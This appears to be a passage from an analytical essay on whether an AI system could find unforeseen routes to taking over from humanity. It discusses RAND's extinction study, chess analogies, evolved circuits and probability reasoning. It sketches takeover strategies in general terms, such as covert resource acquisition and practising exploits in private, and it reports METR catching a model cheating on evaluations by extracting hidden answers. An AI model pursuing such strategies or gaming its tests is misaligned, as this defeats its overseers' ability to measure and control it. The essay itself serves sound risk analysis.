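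Designers can sometimes get around this difficulty by avoiding parts whose behaviour is hard to predict. The same commenter suggested that an AI system would do this, accepting a more complicated design to make its predictions more reliable. It is unclear how well this would work for something really new.

The post also quotes a LessWrong user who argues that an AI system could not mass-produce such machines simply by breaking into a factory's computers and ordering something new. Even highly automated factories make particular products, need physical adjustments before they can make others, and rely on people to bring in materials and finish the work. A computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go through a production line that is already running. A superintelligence might shorten this, but it would first have to design and install faster machines.

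Critics of the post replied that an AI system might need only a few specialised devices, which are much easier to make than a whole industry's worth. Another commenter agreed that the system would need a lot of trial and error but doubted that it would be as slow as people are, especially if people cooperated. Secrecy would limit the system to what it can get without attracting attention, because it can use whole laboratories and supply chains only by working openly, where people can see what it is doing.

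*Contra EY* predicts that AI systems will spend decades persuading people to hand over supply chains and run complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and will get rid of humanity once they no longer need it. On this account, the need for experiments delays a takeover but doesn't prevent one. The delay could still be very valuable if people used it to find out what the systems were doing.

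People might also shorten the delay without any prompting from AI. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update will one day be enough to make millions of robots serve AI-enabled adversaries. If companies build those robots for ordinary commercial reasons, no AI system will have to invent or manufacture them. In the same paper, RAND expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

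The need for experiments is also less of a bottleneck if an AI system could take over with existing technology, because it would not have to wait for new inventions. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, deliberately assumes a system that has no advanced nanotechnology, makes no revolutionary scientific discoveries, does not rapidly improve itself, and is no better at manipulation than the best human con artist. It argues that speed, memory and superior planning would still make the system dangerous in a world where people deal with each other online and anyone can rent computing power. It accepts that the same system could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, so the danger depends on its surroundings. Whether existing technology would be enough for a takeover is a separate question, and the answer depends on more than how fast an AI system thinks.

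### How quickly people hand things over

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives a different reason to expect slow effects. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it considers "normal" even though they changed almost everything, and contrasts this view with seeing AI as an autonomous superintelligent being.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into useful products, and from diffusion, in which the products spread through society. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention. Where mistakes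 would be dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what is technically possible, because institutions, organisations and regulators move slowly.

If they are right, AI systems will not soon run power grids or armies unsupervised, and people will have time to correct mistakes. Driverless taxis fit the pattern. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and driverless taxis took more than a decade to become a regular service in parts of a few cities.

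Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that people will quickly give AI systems control of dangerous machinery, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system could take control without permission. A system that broke into a computer network or paid someone to act for it would bypass the procurement committees and safety reviews that slow adoption, though it would find only the machinery that people had already connected.

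*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection to the argument. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow start is compatible with a later stage that has no precedent. A slow start is also compatible with a slow takeover, in which people hand over one decision after another. Such a takeover would happen through the diffusion of AI, so slow diffusion would only make it take longer.

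### From good advice to physical work

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that tests and exams are a poor measure of how useful AI is in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a laboratory. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading AI models with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

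Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The available models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, from families that had outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. They greatly overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

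Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members generally got further before they stopped. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and a very large one looks improbable for these people and these models.

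The trial supports the sceptic on one point, that giving excellent advice doesn't automatically provide an AI system with people skilled enough to carry it out. But it tested novices with models from mid-2025, and the researchers caution against treating the results as a worst case. They expect both the models and people's skill in using them to change. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory.

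An AI system with money would presumably hire experts instead of students. That would remove much of the difficulty that the trial measured, but it would make refusal a problem again, because an expert is much more likely than a novice to realise what the work is for.

### Routes that nobody searched

The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. How much this objection matters depends on why RAND found each route so difficult.

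Some obstacles apply to only one route to extinction, such as the likelihood that the world's nuclear weapons would leave survivors, but others apply far more widely. Since people live almost everywhere, any route has to reach the most remote of them. The last stages will also probably take place after the economy that supports AI systems has collapsed. Both are reasons to expect even an unlisted route to be hard. We can therefore learn more about unexamined routes from the list of four requirements than from the three verdicts.

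The search also left out combinations of the threats it covered. Three methods can be used in seven ways, alone or together, and four of those involve more than one method. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might well combine them, and that people who survived one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Finding that each method is insufficient alone does not rule out that a combination would be enough.

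Governments and scientists have studied the listed threats for decades and regard them as exceptionally destructive, which is some reason to think the list includes the worst of the known dangers. *Set Sail For Fail?* adds that people roughly know the laws of physics, which limits how surprising an unlisted route could be. The details of an AI system's plan might be alien, but its main steps, such as acquiring resources and finding ways to give people orders, would probably be recognisable. Physics is a loose limit, though, because every fraud, coup and computer virus in history has been consistent with its laws, and knowing those laws would not have helped anyone to predict them.

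The reasons extinction is difficult by any route are much weaker for takeover. An AI system could gain control without reaching every village, and it would not need to cause an economic collapse that it would then have to survive. Repeating RAND's exercise for takeover would require starting with different questions, such as which institutions a country cannot function without and how much time its people would have to regain control of one.

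## The argument that a more capable system will find routes nobody foresaw

RAND studied three routes to extinction, and its critics replied that an advanced AI system would not have to use any of them. Behind this reply is a more general argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has made for many years. A system that is much better than people at finding ways to win would find some that people had missed, so it should not reassure anyone that they cannot see how it would win. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

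1. Greater capability includes the ability to find means that less capable parties do not foresee.
2. One can therefore predict that the more capable party will win without predicting its moves.
3. The physical and social world leaves room for such means.
4. AI systems will become capable enough to find and use them.
5. So people's failure to name a route to takeover is weak evidence that none exists.

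Someone could accept this modest conclusion and still think that no route exists, but they would need another reason. People who make the argument often want the stronger conclusion that an AI system that tried to take over would succeed, which would follow only if the more capable party won every kind of contest. The modest conclusion requires only that people are bad at searching for such routes, so it could be right even if the stronger one is wrong.

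*The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, suggests testing claims about greater capability by deleting the word "intelligence" and checking whether the claim has changed. For example, the claim that an AI system will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world becomes the claim that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world, which is the same prediction with less apparent support. The word "capable" can be just as empty, as in Dung's premise about AI that is capable of disempowering humanity. To predict whether a system will succeed at a task, we have to measure its capability by something other than success at that task, such as results in earlier contests, and then show that those results carry over.

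### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess provides a measure of this kind. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could see, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief about Kasparov is a prediction about how the game will end. He puts most of his probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, so a draw or a loss would count against the belief.

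In his other example, a friend drives a passenger to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can confidently predict that they will arrive. In such cases, Yudkowsky writes, "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence".

He specifies that the passenger must know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. The passenger also assumes that there is a road. If the only bridge has collapsed, a better driver will not get them there any sooner. Even if an AI system wanted to take over, its success would depend on its planning ability, its knowledge of the world, and whether a route to takeover existed. Confidence in one of these does not justify confidence in the others.

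In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again use chess to argue that people would lose to an AI system that was generally more competent than they are, just as they would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program. They add that nobody could predict exactly how the system would win, because that would take someone as good at achieving goals as the system itself.

The gap in chess is certainly enormous. Chess players have ratings, known as Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

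E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In *Just how good are modern chess computers?*, the LessWrong user nem gives Stockfish 17 a rating of 3,640. An amateur rated 1,100 would have an expected score of about one in two million against it. That figure extrapolates far beyond any games people have played, but nobody seriously doubts who would win. According to nem, by 2016 no human had beaten a top program for almost a decade.

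Stockfish has beaten strong chess players again and again, so we can safely predict, without reasoning from its intelligence, that it will win another game. No AI system has a record of contests against humanity as a whole, so a prediction that one would win has to be based on its performance at other things.

### What chess leaves out

In chess, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times at almost no cost. A system planning a takeover would have none of these advantages. It would not know everything people knew about it, or which of its messages they were reading. Neither the system nor the people opposing it would have to follow set rules, and people could try to shut it down.

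The two sides in chess also begin with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal had roughly one chance in a million of winning a normal game.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's material advantage | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
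| One rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| The queen | 30% | about 90% |

When the program played without only a knight, titotal lost every game. But titotal found a report of a grandmaster who won 80% of such games against another strong program, Komodo. A large enough advantage in resources can therefore make up for a huge difference in skill, and a skilled defender needs a smaller advantage. People would start with nearly all the resources, since they own the factories, the armies and the computers that AI systems run on.

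The experiment can't be used to estimate how large a material advantage would protect humanity, because no one knows how resources such as power stations compare with chess pieces. It is also unusually hard to recover from a bad start in chess, because a player can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, whereas an AI system could acquire money and helpers as it went along. Whether people noticed this in time would matter more than how much they owned at the beginning.

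A reader of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that chess lacks the uncertainty of ordinary life. Somebody much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather on a particular day next year any better. The reader argued that with so much uncertainty, greater intelligence helps on average over a very long time but might make no difference in a single contest, even a struggle for world domination. This is a good reason to doubt plans that depend on predicting events far ahead, but it is less of an objection to plans that work in many circumstances, or to a system that waits for a good opportunity.

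Noughts and crosses shows a different limit. A player who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, so a superintelligence playing by the rules could never beat a careful child. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, another of Yudkowsky's pages, accepts this but adds that it holds only while the game is cut off from everything else. If the system could get onto the internet, it might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Yudkowsky argues that "the real world is a much more complicated domain than Tic-Tac-Toe".

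He calls such settings "rich". *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to our own intelligence if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if what we know of how it works does not let us easily set absolute limits on what someone could achieve in it. The page arranges examples on a spectrum from abstract noughts and crosses, through chess, Go and the human brain, to the internet and the real world.

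The real world is obviously rich by this definition, but the definition is about what people can rule out, so it doesn't show that a route to any particular goal exists. Nobody can search every strategy for persuading everyone on Earth to move to Belgium, yet it's doubtful that any would work. A rich world would also contain defences that nobody has foreseen. So the premise that the world leaves room for unforeseen means is well supported for means in general, but much less so for means of gaining and keeping control over everyone.

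### How much room there is above human performance

Even where people can be beaten, they may not be beatable by much. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and argues that it varies from task to task. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, sees little headroom in three kinds of task:

- People already come close to the best possible performance, as in noughts and crosses or solving a Rubik's cube.
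- People already get most of the value there is to get. A better designer could improve the fork, but forks are already about 95% as good as they can be.
- Doing better quickly becomes too hard for anyone, as in forecasting the weather far ahead.

She expects much more headroom where thinking speed limits the work, or where people use very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, for example, so someone might have predicted before calculators existed that machines would be far better at arithmetic. Competition is a mixed case because a slightly better competitor can keep winning, but each improvement may also provoke a response. Much better advertising might soon make customers much more resistant to it.

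Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she does not think this is obvious. The persuasion experiments fit this mixed picture. The AI models' lead over the debaters seemed to come from writing more and faster, which suggests headroom in speed, but there was no sign that the models had discovered a kind of argument that people cannot resist.

Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. She points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI system might have none of them. The comparison with elephants is weak, because elephants have not tried to rule gnats. The point about income is better, though one could answer that human minds are so similar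 that the differences between them reveal little about a superintelligence. Grace replies that human abilities vary a great deal. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and chess programs took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion level.

Grace also points out that building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician. We should therefore not expect a system somewhat smarter than von Neumann to outdo a whole society. But AI systems can run as many copies, and Grace thinks the result depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably could not take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

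Between these extremes, the argument does not indicate how much capability would be enough. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Lawfare similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for leaving open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Circuits that nobody designed

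There is good evidence, some of it from physical hardware, that an automatic search can find solutions its designers had not considered. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many random designs, tests them, and breeds new ones from those that score best. He wanted a circuit that could tell a signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, giving a steady output of five volts for one and zero for the other.

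An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or some other timing component, but Thompson provided neither. He used a corner of a reconfigurable chip, with 100 cells that a computer could connect in different ways by setting 1,800 bits. Each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times too fast to time the signals in any obvious way. Many people thought the task was impossible.

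The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the chip ten half-second bursts of the two signals in random order, and scored the string on how much the chip's average output differed between the signals. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining high-scoring strings and altering bits at random, typically two or three in each.

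In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant five volts. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 650 it was starting to respond differently to the two signals, and by about generation 4,100 the last unwanted spikes in the output had disappeared. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

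Thompson then froze cells one by one to see which mattered, and found that the circuit was using only 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The chip's designers had intended its parts to behave as digital switches, and people who thought of them that way had left out the physical effects the circuit depended on.

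Six years later, Bird and Layzell (2002) reported an even odder result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second, using ten transistors and no capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. Since a random network of transistors rarely oscillates, he also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, so that the search had something to improve on.

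Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seemed to be picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them, and these signals were steady enough during each measurement, which lasted two thousandths of a second, to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring rule did not exclude circuits that worked this way. Another circuit stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

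Both searches succeeded by trying a very large number of designs and keeping the better ones, using programs that did not understand electronics and were not intelligent in the usual sense. This helps the argument, because if blind trial and error can go beyond what experts expected, a system that can also reason might do so more often. For the same reason, the experiments can't be used to measure how much reasoning adds.

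The results were also fragile. Thompson's circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though a hundred more generations produced a perfect circuit there. Bird and Layzell also found that their circuits did not always work in other conditions. A route to takeover that depended on such specific conditions might fail if someone changed them, even unknowingly.

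It is harder to tell how often searches produce surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolutionary programs found solutions that researchers had not considered or had thought impossible. Its organisers used mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, so people sent in surprises and had no reason to report the many runs that produced something ordinary or nothing useful.

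### Unintended and unforeseen solutions in current AI models

AI models now find unintended solutions too, often enough to make the models difficult to test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, used a set of software tasks to try to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

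METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
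|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The figure of over 270 hours therefore shows that the model could often get the result the test rewarded without doing the work the test was meant to measure, not that it could do seven weeks of honest work.

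These solutions were unintended, but METR had foreseen that something like them might happen. It had defined cheating and was looking for examples. It found them in its own tests, where it could read the model's reasoning, and warned that a future model that seemed to misbehave much less might simply have learned to avoid detection. Companies disclosed during 2026 that, outside such tests, their AI agents had acted on real computer systems without authorisation.

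Mathematics provides clearer examples of solutions that nobody had foreseen. A website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of the hardest and most interesting unsolved ones into a test for AI models. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

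Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, published the results on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Most of the remaining problems had between two and five failed attempts each.

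Experts had failed to solve the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but this was evidently weak evidence that AI could not solve them, and it soon became weaker. By 29 October, according to the benchmark's page, 17 had solutions, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. AI proofs have sometimes used unexpected methods. Quanta Magazine described one that relied on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

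But 51 of the problems remained unsolved. And a mathematical conjecture is normally either true or false, so there is usually an answer to find, and a model gets credit for proving or disproving it. By contrast, there may be no route to takeover, in which case greater ability will not produce one.

### Failed attempts and opponents

Thompson's program could fail about a quarter of a million times, and each failure took only five seconds of testing. Nearly every failure also provided useful information, because the score rose whenever a circuit got slightly better. His earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below a certain voltage, failed. A model working on an Erdős problem also gets a definite answer, because Lean either accepts a proof or does not, although mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE,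 2026).

An AI system attempting a takeover would usually learn less from each try and risk more. It could tell whether it had obtained some money or access to a computer, but not whether these would eventually give it control that people could not reverse. A failed attempt might also lead people to shut it down. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success, and that each failure has a probability q of ending all further attempts. If the attempts are otherwise alike, the chance that one of them eventually succeeds is

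S = p / (p + q − pq).

Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. If failure never prevents another attempt, a system that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If one failure in a hundred ends the attempts, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%, and if one in ten does, to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would differ from one another because both sides would learn from them. But the example shows why a method that works very well in a laboratory may do badly when somebody is watching for mistakes.

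Yudkowsky argues in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that if people get the safety of a superhuman AI wrong on the first try, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes", because everyone is dead. That is true if the first serious takeover attempt succeeds. If it fails and people recognise it as a takeover attempt, they can learn from it, and the next attempt should be harder.

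The chip and the conjectures also did not react to the search for a solution. A transistor does not change its behaviour when a circuit uses it, and an Erdős problem does not get harder after the first attempt. People would react by changing passwords, disconnecting machines and warning each other. A chess opponent reacts too, but has to obey the rules and gets no help. People facing an AI system would have help from other people and probably from other AI models, so Grace argues that the fair comparison is between an AI system and humans with the best tools available.

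These differences are smaller for some parts of a takeover than for others. A system could search a private copy of a program for flaws any number of times, and nobody would notice the failures. It could also practise persuasion in ordinary conversations. Physical experiments would be slower and harder to hide, and nobody can rehearse seizing power over a whole society. So unforeseen solutions are most likely in the steps that a system can practise easily and in private.

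The premise that AI systems will become capable enough to take over is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how much capability that would require. In June, METR still thought that AI systems' lack of capability limited the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than their good behaviour did. Their abilities have been rising quickly, as the Erdős results show, but rapid progress on tasks whose results can be reliably checked may not carry over to other tasks.

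As with RAND's three routes, people's failure to name a route is therefore stronger evidence that none exists when the obstacle would affect every route rather than just one. Failing to see how a system would get into a particular computer is very weak evidence, but it is more significant if we can't see how the system would stop people from taking back control once they noticed they were losing it.

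## How much probability to leave for routes nobody has named

Anyone who suggests that an AI system might take over will eventually be asked how, and the question is hard to answer well. A detailed story is almost certainly wrong, because every detail in it has to come true. "By some means that nobody has thought of" avoids that problem, but it sounds empty and gives a listener nothing to check. Stubborn people on either side can therefore avoid reconsidering their views. A sceptic can dismiss the story as science fiction and the vaguer answer as hand-waving, and a believer can say that the story was only an illustration whenever somebody finds a flaw in it.

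Both of them are confusing the probability that a particular story comes true with the probability that some route works. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, each with a 2% chance of working, and that whether one works has no bearing on the others. Then

P(some route works) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Nobody could name a route with more than a 2% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 18%.

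The total depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If all ten depend on the same difficult step, such as stopping people from taking back control, they may all work or all fail together, which would make the total 2%. If no two of them could both work, the total is 20%. In general, the total is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities. Routes that nobody has named can't lower the total, but they may add very little to it.

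Possible routes to AI takeover differ from raffle tickets because nothing guarantees that any of them would work. In a raffle with 10,000 tickets, each ticket is very unlikely to win, but one will because the organisers have promised to draw a winner.

Some details in a takeover story matter much less than others. If the AI system steals money from a particular bank, and that bank has excellent security, the system could try another bank or earn the money instead. The step in which people lose the ability to take back control is much harder to replace, because every takeover story needs such a step. A fair answer to "How, exactly?" would leave out the replaceable details and give evidence for the steps that remain.

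### How stories and lists affect people's estimates

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested what detail does to people's judgement. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Any flood of the second kind would also count as one of the first, so it cannot be more probable. But the average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

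Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Many of the 115 forecasters in the study used scenarios in their work.

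Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so the study shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. The story about Poland may have made its readers too confident. Or the forecasters who had no story may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland. In that case, someone who hasn't heard of any way AI takeover might happen could underestimate its probability for the same reason.

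Other experiments in the paper show that people also make the mistake when they can compare the two statements directly. In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. The error was less common when students chose which statement to bet on (56%), or when graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated how likely each statement was (36%).

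Yudkowsky warns of this danger in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he uses the forecasters' answers to caution readers about futurists who add details that make their predictions seem more plausible but less probable. This is a respectable reason to refuse to describe exactly how an AI system would win, but someone who leaves out the details still needs other evidence that some route exists.

Tversky and Kahneman add that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Both sides of the takeover dispute can make this mistake. A believer who pictures an AI system carrying out its plan may overlook the many small things that could go wrong. A sceptic who pictures people noticing the system and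 switching it off is also imagining a plan that succeeds, and may overlook the many ways it could fail.

A different experiment suggests that people give too little probability to possibilities they are not shown. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to organise the ways a complicated system could fail. The full version had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

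Some participants saw a tree from which the psychologists had removed three of the six main branches. They still had the branch for all other problems, and the instructions warned them that the main branches probably did not cover everything. If they had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "other" would have risen by the whole amount that people with the full tree gave to those branches. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), the same three psychologists report the averages:

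| Participants with a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief should have moved 39 percentage points to "other", but they moved about six. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, did better but still moved less than half of what they should have. Only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 saw the full one, so their exact figures don't mean much.

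In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. This may matter more for AI, because it suggests that someone who reads a short list of routes to takeover may underestimate the total probability of takeover as well as the share that belongs to "other".

A more charitable explanation is that participants reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the most important problems. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test this explanation against two others: that people don't think of causes they can't see, and that they are unsure which causes belong under which branch. Trusting the list would be sensible if its makers had earned that trust. Readers of the RAND study might assume that its three routes to extinction were the most likely, and they might well be right, but RAND did not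 claim to have searched for all the others.

The fault-tree experiment also differs from the takeover question because participants knew that the car had failed to start, whereas nobody knows whether there is a route to takeover. The participants' estimates therefore had to add up to 100%, and whatever they took from one branch had to go to another. The experiment is a reason to suspect that people give too little to "other", but it doesn't show how much they should give, and participants who saw the full tree gave it only 7.8%.

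We also can't assume that the effects of stories and lists cancel out, because someone can overrate a vivid story about AI and underrate everything that isn't in it. Public discussion may make this worse. Slovic and colleagues point out that talking about an improbable danger can make it easier to imagine, and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is scientists who drew attention to the remote risks of recombinant DNA research, and soon regretted it when people speculated about laboratories full of monsters.

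### When the argument itself may be wrong

There is always some chance that an argument that takeover is almost impossible contains a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for this, focusing mainly on calculations that put the probability of a catastrophe extremely low.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, A must be either true or false, so

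P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X if A is true, which mathematicians write as P(X|A). Doing the same for the other term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe X is calculating P(X|A), the probability of X given that the expert's argument is sound (A). Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Similarly, if an argument concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) may be higher because the argument may be flawed.

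Applied to AI, let X be a takeover this century. A sceptic has an argument which, if sound, puts its probability at one in a million. The sceptic is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks that takeover would have a 2% chance of happening otherwise. The overall probability is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A believer has an argument which, if sound, puts the probability at 50%. But the believer is only 30% sure of it, and thinks that takeover would have a 1% chance otherwise. This time the overall probability is

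0.5 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.157, or about 16%.

All these figures are invented. What matters is how the results change when someone alters the chance of takeover if the argument is unsound:

| Chance of takeover if the argument is unsound | Sceptic's result | Believer's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 15.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 15.7% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 36% |

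The sceptic's result is almost exactly proportional to this figure. With the original 2%, more than 99.9% of the result comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the sceptic improved the argument so that it gave one in a billion instead of one in a million, the result would still be 0.1%. The argument doesn't cover the case where it is unsound, so the sceptic has to get the 2% from somewhere else, and may have put much less thought into it than into the argument.

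The believer's result depends mostly on how much they trust the argument. If that trust doubled to 60%, the result would rise to about 30%. The believer also needs to estimate the probability of takeover if the argument is unsound, but that estimate has to be quite large to make much difference.

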